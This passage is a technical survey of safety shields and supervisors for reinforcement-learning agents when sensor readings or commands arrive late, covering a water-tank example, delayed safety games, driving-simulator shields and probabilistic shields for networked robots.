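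His undecidability result concerns responsiveness properties, which require that certain events eventually receive a response. According to Zhu and colleagues' overview, he proved that no algorithm can always determine whether two controllers exist that satisfy a given set of these properties. This holds both for communication with unbounded delay and for no communication at all. With bounded delay, he showed that an algorithm can decide joint observability, that is, whether the controllers' combined observations are enough to tell legal histories from illegal ones. Joint observability concerns only the information available to the controllers, so deciding it does not settle whether suitable controllers exist.

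Other versions of the problem have similar limits. Zhu and colleagues also describe the problem of finding controllers that make the system bisimilar to its specification. It is undecidable in general, but decidable for finite-state controllers if the delay is bounded or if every cycle of the system contains an event that all controllers observe. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Kalyon and colleagues that is directly about safety. When the parts of a distributed system communicate through unbounded queues, no algorithm can always determine whether controllers exist that keep the system out of a set of bad states.

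A designer can still check a particular set of supervisors. Zhang and colleagues' test always terminates, even with unlimited delay, because the supervisors are given and each channel holds only one message. Splitting a synchronous supervisor and then testing the parts, as Schouten and colleagues did, therefore avoids the undecidable problem. If the test fails, however, another set of supervisors might still work.

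### Shields for several learning agents

The safety game that Alshiekh and colleagues use proceeds in rounds. A shield computed from such a game for several agents has to choose or correct one combination of their actions in each round, so it assumes that the agents share a time step. Treating another agent as an adversary, as in the shielding survey's demonstration with two drones, does not remove this assumption, because both drones still move in the rounds of one game.

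Suppose instead that each drone has its own shield, runs at its own pace, and reports its position by radio. Both drones approach the same empty cell. Each shield has an old report showing the other drone at a safe distance, so both shields permit the move and the drones collide. In Schouten and colleagues' terms, one drone's move and the late report of the other drone's move are neither independent nor mutually exclusive.

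Both moves are controllable, so a lock on the cell, granted by a token, would prevent the collision. But a drone without the token has to wait, and the shield has to ensure that waiting is safe. A drone that can hover may request the token at the edge of the cell. A drone that the wind is pushing forward has to request it earlier, while it can still turn away, so the safety game must include the time the token takes to arrive.

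The drones could also do without tokens if the delay has a known limit. Each shield would then treat as occupied every cell the other drone could have reached since its last report, which keeps the drones further apart than necessary. A third option is to make every agent wait in each round until all the others have reported, which enforces the common time step. The synchronous proof then applies unchanged, but the system runs only as fast as its slowest agent, and all the agents halt if one stops reporting.

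## A water-tank learner whose shield reads the level late

The first shields for reinforcement learning had a common time step, which independent drones lack. Alshiekh and colleagues developed these shields in 2017 from a device that Bloem and others had proposed in 2015 to enforce safety in ordinary reactive systems. In each step, the shield receives the current state, the agent chooses an action, and the environment changes only after that. One of their test cases, a hot-water tank with a single valve, is simple enough that we can work out by hand what happens if the shield reads the water level late.

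### Before or after the choice

A shield placed before the agent gives the learner a new decision problem, the original one without the unsafe actions. This is easy to set up because, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) passes this list to the learner as a mask of yes/no values at every training step.

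A shield placed after the agent also works if the agent has finished training and does not know about the shield. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn when the shield replaces its action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the agent for its choice, or crediting that choice with the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, because a punished agent may still have some unsafe actions in its policy and a credited one has no reason to avoid them.

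The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield picks the first safe one. In a grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment when the shield corrected its choices found the optimal path.

### Why it does not matter what the agent has learned

Alshiekh and colleagues assume the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The designer needs only a conservative abstraction of what can happen next, not the probabilities themselves. The learner must also have access to the shield's state, except in simple cases where the environment's state determines it.

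The proof is by induction on the steps of the safety game. The shield starts in a winning state, meaning one from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. It permits an action only if the action leads to another winning state for every next observation that the abstraction allows. Every winning state has at least one such action, so the shield always has an action to permit and the play never leaves the winning states. The learner only picks among the permitted actions, so the guarantee holds throughout training.

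The shield also blocks only the actions it must. For every blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the abstraction and all observations so far, and in which the action would lead to a violation with non-zero probability, whatever the learner did afterwards.

The induction requires the shield to know the current state, which may be unrealistic, according to the shielding survey. Recent work has concentrated on a different assumption, that the designer knows the environment's dynamics. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a range of possible transition probabilities from data and computes a shield that is safe for the true ones with high confidence. In its experiments, shields computed from single best estimates could violate safety. However, a better model of the dynamics does not shorten the delay in the level reading.

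### The tank

The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second with it shut. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and the agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the level.

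The safe levels, in whole litres, are 1 to 99. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, so the shield permits opening it only at 93 litres or below. Once shut, it must stay shut for three seconds, which can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield permits shutting it only at 4 litres or above. Alshiekh and colleagues state these two thresholds, and the same reasoning gives two more. A valve that has already kept its setting for three seconds may stay open for another second at 97 litres or below, or stay shut for another second at 2 litres or above.

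The safety game has 602 states. Of these, 600 combine one of 100 water levels with one of six valve states, which record whether the valve has been open or shut for one, two, or at least three seconds. The other two represent a violation and an observation that contradicts the model. Computing the shield took less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues placed this shield after two standard learners, Q-learning and SARSA, which estimate the future reward of each action in each state. Both learners found an optimal policy with and without the shield, although the energy function had several local minima that could have trapped them. They needed significantly less time with the shield. The tank was simulated, and the shield received every level reading on time, so the experiment did not test the shield under delay.

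### Q-learning under a supervisor

*Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) applies Ramadge and Wonham's theory directly to a learner. The designer expresses rules about sequences of actions as automata that enter a violation state when the agent breaks a rule. At each step, the supervisor disables every controllable action that would lead to a violation state, and Q-learning chooses among the rest. Because the permitted actions depend on earlier actions, the algorithm keeps a separate table of reward estimates for each combination of automaton states.

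The theory also lets the designer check the rules before training. In one example, a robot must deliver each workpiece to a buffer with room for one piece within five steps of picking it up. If the robot picks up a piece while the buffer is full, it relies on a second robot to empty the buffer in time. The second robot may break down, so the rule is not controllable. Under the largest controllable part of the rule, the first robot waits until the buffer is empty before picking anything up.

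In the main experiment, an agent collects three items in a grid and must not make U-turns. While carrying all three, it may drop the first, which is an uncontrollable event. It must then immediately put down the other two and pick up all three again in order. After 500,000 training episodes, the agent completed the task about 95% of the time while still trying occasional random actions. Once these were switched off, it completed the task optimally every time.

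Raman and colleagues also assume synchronous execution, since their automata take a step with every decision the agent makes. Delay would affect their two rules differently. The ban on U-turns concerns only the agent's own actions, which the supervisor can record without a sensor, so late readings cannot cause a violation. The rule about dropped items depends on an outside event, and if the report of the drop arrives one step late, the supervisor may let the agent walk on instead of putting down the other items. Like the release and the freeze, this rule requires an immediate response, which leaves no margin for delay.

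### When supervision preserves the optimal policy

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the optimal values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and a supervisor may prevent this. In Chen's (2023) *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, the supervisor's decision can depend on how the agent reached a state, so it can forbid an action on one visit and permit it on another. Chen proves that supervision preserves optimality if and only if the requirement *covers* the environment, meaning that for every non-goal state *s* and every action *a*, some permitted history leads to *s* and remains permitted when *a* follows.

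Chen compares two rules in a four-by-four grid, where the agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The first rule forbids two moves to the right in a row. An agent that has just moved right into the second cell of the top row may not continue right, but it may if it reached that cell by moving down, right and up. The rule covers the grid, so supervision preserves optimality. The second rule permits a move to the right only directly after a move down. No move down ends in the top row, so the agent can never try moving right there, and this rule does not cover the grid.

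The theorem assumes a known, deterministic environment in which the supervisor can disable every action. It also concerns learning the best values for the problem *without* the rule. An agent that follows these values may still try to move right twice in a row, which the supervisor would block under the first rule.

This is a demanding standard for a safety shield. Although the tank is not deterministic, we can still identify the actions that its shield never permits at a given level: an open valve at 98 or 99 litres and a shut valve at 1 litre. Every other combination of level and valve setting is possible after some history. For example, the valve may be open at 95 litres if it was already open. The actions that the shield never permits are those that could cause a violation within one second, so no safe policy needs their values. Alshiekh and colleagues accordingly give a weaker guarantee.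 The shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so any learner that converges on such processes also converges under the shield, provided that the shield's responses do not change over time. The learner then finds the best policy that the shield permits.

### The level one second late

Alshiekh and colleagues do not consider delay, so the calculation below is not theirs, though it uses only their flow bounds and valve rule. Suppose every reading reaches the shield one second late and the shield treats it as current.

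Suppose the valve has been open for at least three seconds and the reading is 97. The original shield permits the agent to keep the valve open, because one more second can raise the level only to 99. But the reading is a second old, so the level may already be 99, and another second of inflow can raise it to 101 and overflow the tank. The tank can also run dry. If the valve has been shut for at least three seconds and the reading is 2, the shield permits another second with the valve shut, but the true level may already be 1, and that second can empty the tank.

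The thresholds for switching, 93 and 4, are still safe despite the delay. To protect the valve, a rule requires it to stay shut for three seconds before it opens, so the level cannot have risen since the last reading. If the reading is 93, the true level is 93 or lower, and opening the valve is still safe. Likewise, the valve must stay open for three seconds before it shuts, so the level cannot have fallen since the last reading, and shutting the valve at a reading of 4 is also safe.

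Alshiekh and colleagues' construction has another weakness under delay. It guarantees safety only in environments that fit its abstraction, so it counts the game as won if an observation contradicts the abstraction. The shield then enters what they call a paradise state, where it permits every action from then on. A late reading can trigger this during normal operation. Suppose the valve is shut and the level has just fallen from 50 to 49, but the shield still has the reading of 50. The agent opens the valve. One second later the shield receives the reading of 49, so the level appears to have fallen while the valve was open. The model rules this out, so the shield stops protecting the tank, even though opening the valve was harmless. To prevent this, the shield must match each reading with the command that was in force before it, rather than with the latest command. It would also be safer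 to shut the system down after a contradiction, as Prenzel and Provost's factory controller does, provided that the system has a safe state to stop in.

### The level *d* seconds late

Now let every reading be d seconds old. The shield knows its own commands, so it knows that the valve has been open for o of the last d seconds and shut for the other c, with o + c = d. If the reading is R, the flow bounds give

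R − c ≤ true level ≤ R + 2o.

The shield is safe if it applies the original upper thresholds to the top of this range and the original lower thresholds to the bottom. The rule is simple for delays of up to three seconds because, whenever the agent has a choice, the valve has had only one setting since the reading.

| Decision | Reading on time | One second late | d seconds late (d ≤ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
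| keep the valve open | up to 97 | up to 95 | up to 97 − 2d |
| shut the valve | from 4 | from 4 | from 4 |
| keep the valve shut | from 2 | from 3 | from 2 + d |
| open the valve | up to 93 | up to 93 | up to 93 |

The extra margin is therefore 2 litres at the top and 1 litre at the bottom for each second of delay. No smaller margin would be enough. For example, with a one-second delay and a reading of 96, the true level may be 98, and another second of inflow could bring it to 100.

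At delays of four seconds or more, the switching thresholds fail as well. Suppose the level was 93 four seconds ago, the valve then stayed open for one second, and it has been shut for three. The true level may now be 95, but the original shield still lets the agent open the valve, and three seconds of inflow can raise the level to 101. Using the range avoids this error, since o = 1 puts the top of the range at 95. When o = 1, opening the valve is safe only at readings of 91 or below.

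The corrected shield must also always have a safe choice, and it does for every delay of up to 47 seconds if it knows the starting level. With a delay of d seconds, the range of possible levels is at most 2d litres wide, or 94 litres for d = 47. If the top of the range is 98 or more, the valve can't stay open, but the bottom is then at least 4, so the valve may shut. If the bottom is 1, the valve can't stay shut, but the last three seconds without inflow narrow the range to at most 91 litres. The top is then at most 92, so the valve may open.

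Long delays take away much of the agent's freedom. If readings are 20 seconds old and the valve has not moved in that time, the agent may keep an open valve open only if the reading is 57 or lower, and a shut valve shut only if the reading is 22 or higher. These limits may prevent it from holding the level at which the heater uses least energy. The shield needs no extra states for delays of up to three seconds, because its six valve states already determine the last three commands. For longer delays, it has to store more past commands. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) automates such calculations by adding the worst-case delay to the safety game.

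The tank tolerates delay, unlike the release example, because its level changes at a limited rate and the shield knows its own commands.

### Late readings, late commands and slow agents

Late commands have almost the same effect as late readings. Suppose the shield reads 97 on time, but each command takes a second to reach the valve, and an earlier command to keep it open is still on its way. The level may be 99 when the next command takes effect, and if that command also keeps the valve open, the tank can overflow. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) credits Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht with showing in 2003 that the two kinds of delay are equivalent if the delay is constant. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that in both cases, the last observed state and the actions whose outcomes are still unknown describe the situation completely. For the tank, these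 are the reading R and the last d commands, so the same margins apply. If readings and commands are both late, the delays add up.

The equivalence no longer holds when the delay varies. Suppose the shield sends "open" and then "shut" three seconds later. If the first command takes two seconds to arrive and the second takes one, the valve stays open for only two seconds, which breaks the wear rule. Late readings could not cause this violation, because the rule concerns only the shield's own commands.

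A slow agent is a different problem, because the real world keeps changing while the agent computes, and the chosen action may no longer be appropriate when the agent takes it. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) points out that most reinforcement learning software accepts an action and immediately returns the next state, so the simulated world stands still while the agent computes.

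They tested this with a robot arm that moved towards an egg until a person pressed a button. Standard SARSA finishes a learning update between observing the button and acting, whereas their reactive version acts first and learns afterwards. Each agent ran for 80 episodes with 50 milliseconds added to every update, and the standard agent failed to stop in time more than four times as often as the reactive one. The reactive agent did about as well as a hard-wired stop. But acting first removes only the delay caused by learning. Large neural networks also take longer to choose an action, and *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) identifies this as a concern for systems that must react quickly.

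How the shield operates determines whether its guarantee covers a slow agent. Suppose the shield acts before the agent, reads the level on time as 97, and lists both "open" and "shut" as safe. The valve stays open while the agent computes its choice. If the agent chooses "open" after one second, the level may already be 99, but the outdated list still permits that choice, so the tank can overflow. If the agent takes two seconds, the tank may overflow before the agent chooses.

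A shield placed after the agent can avoid both failures if it runs on its own clock. Every second, it takes the current reading and treats a missing answer as a choice to leave the valve as it is. If that is unsafe, the shield switches the valve itself. When a late answer arrives, the shield checks it against the current level. A slow agent then produces the same runs as a fast one that often chooses to leave the valve alone. The proof covers every choice an agent can make, so no extra margin is needed.

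The guarantee can cover any delay between the agent and the shield, but not a delay between the shield and the tank. If the agent runs in a distant data centre, a designer should put the shield next to the valve, with its own level sensor. Messages to and from the agent can then take any length of time without endangering the tank, although the agent may use more energy because it acts on old information.

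## Driving and gridworld shields built for a worst-case delay

A designer can remove most of the tank's delay by putting the shield next to the valve. A car's shield is already in the car, but its information is still old because software takes time to find a pedestrian in a camera image and other cars send their reports over a radio channel with little capacity. Working out by hand where the cars and pedestrians could be by now is also harder than bounding a water level. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2018), in *What's to Come is Still Unsure?*, developed an algorithm that does this for any finite safety game. Their longer article, *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure* (2020), also covers messages that arrive out of order or get lost. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, used the algorithm to build shields and tested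 them in a gridworld and a driving simulator.

### Playing a safety game on old information

In these games, the controller and the environment take turns. With a delay of δ, the controller has to choose each action based only on the play up to δ moves earlier. It begins with a fixed sequence of actions because no reading has arrived yet. Chen and colleagues measure delay in single moves, so a delay of 2 is one full round.

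They show that, as with the water tank, only the total delay of readings and commands matters. A longer delay can make a game harder but never easier, because a strategy for a long delay also works for a shorter one if the controller waits before using each reading.

A controller can choose a safe action from the current state alone when there is no delay, but with delay it must also remember the actions it has already sent. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a game that has three controller states and two actions, *a* and *b*.

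| State | *a* leads to | *b* leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 (the environment chooses) | a violation |
| 3 | a violation | 1 or 2 (the environment chooses) |

Suppose every reading is one round old and the latest shows state 1. If the action in transit is *a*, the next action will take effect in state 2 and must also be *a*. If the action in transit is *b*, the next action will take effect in state 3 and must also be *b*. The reading is the same in both cases, so a controller that ignores its own earlier actions will eventually choose wrongly.

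With a delay of two rounds, memory no longer helps. Suppose the controller reads state 2. It must have sent *a* for that state, after which the game is in state 1 or 3. The controller must then have sent *b*, the only action safe in both. The game may now be in state 2 or 3, and no action is safe in both.

Sometimes neither side has a winning strategy. In another of their examples, the environment shows heads or tails and the controller must immediately show the same. This is trivial without delay, but with any delay the controller cannot be sure of winning. Neither can the environment, because the controller might guess correctly every time. So if the algorithm finds no shield, no controller can guarantee safety, but the environment may still be unable to force a violation.

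*On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) extends this theory by relating these games to an older kind in which delay is an advantage, because the delayed player sees some of the opponent's next moves before choosing. In the journal version, Fränzle, Kröger, Winter and colleagues (2025) add controllers that choose actions at random, and ask whether such a controller can win with at least a given probability. This guarantee is weaker than the absolute safety that the shields below provide.

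### Discarding lost states early

The direct way to solve a delayed game is to add a queue of actions to the game graph. Each new state consists of an old state and the actions in transit, so each round of delay multiplies the number of states by the number of actions.

Chen and colleagues' main test is a game in which a robot must avoid a child in a room with two obstacles. In a room of 4 by 5 cells, the game has 360 states and the robot has nine actions. With a delay of two rounds, 81 combinations of actions can be in transit, which gives 29,160 states, plus 82 for the start of the game.

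Their algorithm instead raises the delay gradually. It first computes the maximally permissive strategy without delay. For a delay of one round, it pairs each reading with each action that could be in transit and finds every state the game could be in after that action. It then permits only the next actions that the undelayed strategy permits in all of these states. If no action remains, the controller must never reach this situation, so the algorithm also removes the earlier actions that could lead there. It derives the strategy for a two-round delay from the one-round strategy in the same way, and so on.

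If the controller cannot guarantee safety from a state at one delay, it cannot do so at any longer delay, so the algorithm saves work by discarding that state before adding another action to the queue. Each intermediate strategy must be maximally permissive, because an action that seems unnecessary at one delay may be the only safe one left at the next.

The algorithm's running time still grows exponentially with the delay in the worst case. In the room of 4 by 5 cells, however, it took 0.63 seconds for a delay of three moves, while the direct method took 3,085 seconds. Chen and colleagues also compared the algorithm with SafetySynth, a competition-winning solver that represents large sets of states compactly, in a room of 7 by 7 cells with a child that moves only left or down. SafetySynth was faster without delay, taking 1.2 seconds to the algorithm's 3.6, but with a delay of five moves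 it took 2,225 seconds and the algorithm took 33.

The algorithm can also find the longest delay at which the controller can guarantee safety. When the child could move in all four directions, the robot could tolerate one round of delay but not two in every room from 4 by 4 to 7 by 8 cells.

### Messages that overtake each other or get lost

The basic game assumes that every message takes exactly the same time, so messages arrive in order. On a real network, the delay usually varies below some maximum. Chen and colleagues prove that this variation does not affect whether a winning strategy exists, provided that every message has a timestamp. As in Rashidinejad and colleagues' model, holding early messages until the maximum delay has passed restores the constant delay but loses the advantage of fresher information.

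Holding early commands also solves a problem from the water tank example, where the valve could shut too soon because "open" took longer to arrive than "shut". If the valve carries out both commands at their scheduled times, it stays open for as long as intended.

When messages can be lost, the controller must still have a reading at most k rounds old at each of its turns. A winning strategy then exists exactly when one exists for a constant delay of k rounds. Whenever a reading arrives, the controller computes an action for the current round and fallback actions for the next k rounds, in case no more readings arrive. If commands can also be lost, it sends all these actions each time and the plant stores them. While readings are fresh, the controller may use a less strict strategy for a shorter delay, but it must stay in states it could still handle with a delay of k rounds.

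Chen and colleagues take this requirement to cover a channel that delays messages by up to k rounds and loses up to k messages in a row, but it doesn't if delay and loss occur together. Suppose k is 1, the reading from round 10 arrives in round 11, the reading from round 11 is lost, and the reading from round 12 arrives in round 13. In round 12, the newest available reading is two rounds old. A designer should therefore add the two limits and, in this example, compute a strategy for a delay of two rounds.

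### From the game to a shield

Cano Córdoba and colleagues count delay in steps, each of which contains one move by the environment and one by the agent. They compute a delay-resilient shield in four steps:

1. Build a safety game from a model of the environment and a safety specification.
2. Compute the maximally permissive strategy without delay.
3. Extend it to the worst-case delay with Chen and colleagues' algorithm.
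4. Choose a safe replacement for every action that this strategy forbids.

At run time, the shield uses the last reading and the actions in transit to decide whether the strategy permits the agent's proposed action.

To choose the replacement, the shield needs the set of states the system could be in when the action takes effect, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the forward set. Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, gives an example on a grid where the agent and the environment take turns moving a robot by at most one cell. The last reading shows the robot at column 2, row 5, and the command "up" is in transit. After that command, the robot is at column 2, row 6, or in one of the four neighbouring cells if the environment has moved it. If the agent now proposes "right", the robot could end up in any of 13 cells, and the shield permits the action because none of them is forbidden.

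Several replacement actions may be safe, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two values for comparing them. The controllability value of a state is the longest delay at which the shield could still guarantee safety from that state, up to a cut-off they set at three steps. The robustness value is the length of the shortest path to an unsafe state. Since any state in the forward set could be the true one, the shield picks the permitted action with the highest average value over the set.

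In the thesis, a state counts once for every path that leads to it, which treats all paths as equally likely. If they are not, the shield may have to intervene more often, but safety is unaffected because both rules choose only among permitted actions.

The robustness and controllability values agreed in most states of the gridworld described below, but the thesis proves that they can differ by any amount in either direction. A path along a cliff with no wind has a low robustness value because one wrong step is fatal. Its controllability value has no upper limit because an agent that remembers its commands can always work out where it is. Conversely, a system can start far from danger and be unable to tolerate delay. If the controller in the heads-or-tails game loses only on its 100th mistake, even one step of delay still makes safety impossible to guarantee.

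The thesis also covers shields that store only some of the commands in transit. These take less computation to build, because the amount grows exponentially with the number of stored commands instead of the delay. However, the algorithm has to allow for every possible action in place of each missing command. With a delay of δ steps and μ stored commands, the shield can handle a state only if every losing state is at least δ − μ + 1 steps away. For example, with a delay of three steps and one stored command, every losing state must be at least three steps away.

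### The cost of delay in a gridworld

The gridworld experiment extends Chen and colleagues' game of the robot and the child. The robot scores one point for each treasure it collects, and the treasures appear one at a time in random places. The grid has four dead ends where the child could trap the robot. The child moves one cell per step and chases the robot with some randomness. The robot can stay where it is or move up to three cells. The shield must prevent every collision.

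The paper compares the two replacement rules, and the thesis adds a shield placed before the agent. Each number is an average over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, robustness rule | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Score, controllability rule | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Score, shield before the agent | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Interventions, robustness rule | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
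| Interventions, controllability rule | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |
| Interventions, shield before the agent | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |

With the robustness rule, three steps of delay lowered the score by 37% and raised the number of interventions by 34%. The first step caused more than half of the loss in score. Under delay, the shield has to keep the robot farther from the child's last reported position, so some treasures take longer to reach.

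The controllability rule needed fewer interventions at delays of up to two steps, but this advantage disappeared at three. It also takes more computation, because the designer must solve the game for every delay up to the cut-off, whereas a single search of the game graph gives all robustness values. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore used the robustness rule for their driving tests.

In the gridworld, the model and the simulated world follow the same rules, so the safety proof applies exactly and the experiment measures only the negative effects of delay. The driving tests are harder because the model only approximates the simulator.

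### Cars and pedestrians in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues used CARLA, an open simulator for urban driving, and made its standard automatic driver more reckless so that the shield would have to intervene. In the first scenario, this driver's car and another car approach a crossing without traffic lights. The shield must prevent a collision however the other car accelerates or brakes.

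One step of the game lasts 0.5 seconds. The model describes each car by its distance to the crossing, from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2, and its speed, from 0 to 20 metres per second in steps of 1. This gives about 1.15 million combinations for the two cars. A car can accelerate, brake or coast, and its acceleration *a* is accordingly 2, −2 or 0 m/s². In each step of length Δt, the distance *p* and speed *v* change to

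p − vΔt − ½a(Δt)² and v + aΔt.

In the second scenario, the car approaches a crosswalk, and a pedestrian can move 1 metre in any direction per step. A state is unsafe if the car is moving faster than 2 m/s, is less than 5 metres from the pedestrian, and is farther from the crosswalk than the pedestrian is.

| Time to compute the shield | No delay | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
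| Car and pedestrian | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

The designer computes the shield before the car drives, so three minutes is acceptable. But after the first step of delay, each further step multiplies the time by about 3.5. This roughly matches the growth in possible queues, since each added place can hold any one of three actions. If this growth continued, a shield for two cars and ten steps of delay would take about twelve days to compute.

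Without delay, the shield braked continuously until the car was out of danger. With longer delays, it braked earlier and intervened over a longer period, but switched on and off several times. It braked for the worst the other car could do, which often did not happen, so it could return control to the driver when newer readings arrived. It also braked earlier for pedestrians as the delay increased. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the cars' starting positions and speeds and had no collisions in any scenario they tested.

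The proof covers only the states defined as unsafe in the game. For the two cars, these are the states in which both are equally far from the crossing. Taken literally, this condition counts two cars on different roads as unsafe when each is 80 metres from the crossing, though they are in no danger. It also counts them as safe when one is on the crossing and the other is 2 metres away, though they could already be touching. Proving that the cars cannot collide would require a condition that accounts for their size.

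### States with no permitted action

During the driving tests, the system occasionally entered states in which the shield permitted no action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to discretisation errors, which arise because the model divides continuous positions and speeds into steps. They report that the car never violated the safety specification, even in these states.

Such a state can't occur in the game itself, because the strategy permits an action only if a safe action will remain afterwards, whatever the environment does. Each of these states therefore shows that the simulator did something the model excludes. From then on, the proof no longer applies, and the thesis describes the shield's behaviour as undefined.

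Rounding can easily have this effect. A car at 1 m/s covers half a metre per step, but the model's positions are 2 metres apart. If the model rounds to the nearest position after each step, the car never moves in the model, while the simulated car reaches the next position within a few steps. To cover both outcomes, the model has to include both neighbouring positions as possible results of the move. The shield would then be stricter because it would have more possibilities to guard against.

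Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried to be cautious by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power. Overestimating acceleration is cautious if the car should stop, but not if it has to clear the crossing before another car arrives. Delay increases the error, because the shield has to calculate the car's present state from an old reading and the commands in transit. If a car accelerates at 1 m/s² instead of the modelled 2, after three steps it is 1.5 m/s slower and about 1.1 metres further back than the shield calculates.

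The thesis suggests a finer model to reduce rounding errors. The designer should also specify what the shield does when no action is permitted. Full braking is usually safe in front of a crosswalk, but it could leave the car stopped in the middle of a crossing.

### Delay in steps and delay in seconds

The worst-case delay is measured in steps, and the environment makes exactly one move per step, so the model's pedestrian never exceeds 2 m/s, a brisk walk. A child running at 4 m/s could be up to 3 metres outside the range that a shield with three steps of delay allows for. Without delay, the child would be only 1 metre outside the range before the next reading corrected it. Delay therefore also makes it more dangerous to underestimate a pedestrian's top speed.

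As with a remote supervisor, the proof does not cover readings that take longer than the worst-case delay, and a timestamp may show that a reading is late only after it is too late for any shield to guarantee safety. The designer can prepare for late readings by using Chen and colleagues' method for lost messages to compute strategies for several delays, keep the car in states that are safe at the longest delay, and apply the stricter strategies only when readings are old.

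Rounding the delay up to whole steps makes the shield more cautious than necessary, even when the delay is short and constant. Suppose the total delay is 100 milliseconds. The designer cannot round it down to zero, because at 20 m/s the car travels 2 metres before a command takes effect, and the undelayed shield leaves no room for this. Rounding up to one step is safe if the system holds each command until the step ends. The shield then assumes a delay of half a second, in which the car travels 10 metres, so the car has to start braking 8 metres earlier than the true delay requires. If a pedestrian is walking towards the car at 2 m/s, the extra distance is 8.8 metres. In the gridworld, the first step of delay lowered the robot's score by 19% with the robustness rule, and a system with a much shorter delay would lose just as much after rounding up.

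A step of 100 milliseconds would avoid the rounding, but the model would need finer values, because a car's speed changes by only 0.2 m/s in that time. With speeds 0.2 m/s apart and distances 0.4 metres apart, the game for two cars would have about 643 million combinations instead of 1.15 million. A half-second delay would also last five steps instead of one, so there would be 243 possible sequences of commands in transit instead of three.

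Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest using timed games instead, in which time is continuous. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) defines such games for a controller with delay, extending Chen and colleagues' setting from discrete steps to real time. A shield computed from a timed game could use the actual delay of 100 milliseconds, so the car would not have to brake those 8 metres early.

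## Robots and game agents with random delay or limited computing time

A shield built for the worst-case delay treats every reading as if it had been delayed that long. This can be very cautious on a wireless link, where most messages may arrive within a tenth of a second while a few take much longer. Sometimes the worst case is unknown. A designer can instead model how often each delay occurs and accept a small probability of a violation. The shield's own computing time poses a similar problem, since it also varies and may have no known limit.

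### Random delay in a Markov decision process

*Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali, 2023) studies a robot that sends its sensor data to a remote server because its own computer is too weak to process it. A remote program or human operator chooses a command and sends it back, and a shield on the robot checks the command before the robot executes it. The shield's information about the robot's surroundings comes from the server and may be several steps old.

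The robot puts a timestamp on each observation, and the server copies it onto the command. The delay is the current time minus this timestamp. The robot's own clock measures both, so robot and server do not need the shared clock that Rashidinejad and colleagues' supervisors require. Suppose it is step 12 and the latest command is based on the observation from step 10, which makes the delay 2. By step 13, one of three things has happened:

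- No newer command has arrived, and the delay is 3.
- A command based on step 13 has arrived, and the delay is 0.
- A command based on step 11 or 12 has arrived, and the delay is 2 or 1.

In each step, the delay can fall by any amount but rise by at most one. Narasimhan and colleagues describe it by the probability P(τ′ | τ) that the next delay is τ′ if the present delay is τ, for delays up to a maximum.

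They then enlarge the robot's Markov decision process. Each state of the larger process consists of the last reported state, the actions the robot has taken since then, and the current delay. If no newer command arrives, the list of actions grows by one. Otherwise the reported state changes, and the probability of the change is a product. In the example, a drop in the delay from 2 to 0 has the probability

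P(0 | 2) · P(s₁₃ | s₁₀, a₁₀, a₁₁, a₁₂),

where the second factor covers every path the robot could have taken from s₁₀ to s₁₃. If the designer knows only the maximum delay, the method treats every reading as that old, as the driving shields do.

Narasimhan and colleagues count a state of the larger process as unsafe if the last *reported* state is unsafe, so a violation between reports can go uncounted. In the example, the reports jump from step 10 to step 13. If the robot came too close to an obstacle at step 12 and had backed away by step 13, the run would count as safe. A designer can prevent this by changing the original process so that it never leaves an unsafe state, because the next report then always shows the violation. A constant delay doesn't cause this problem because the reports skip no states.

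### From a threshold to a safety probability

For every state and action of the larger process, the algorithm computes the probability that the robot never reaches an unsafe state if it takes this action and then acts as safely as possible. A shield with threshold ε permits an action if this probability is at least ε. If no action qualifies, it permits only the safest one.

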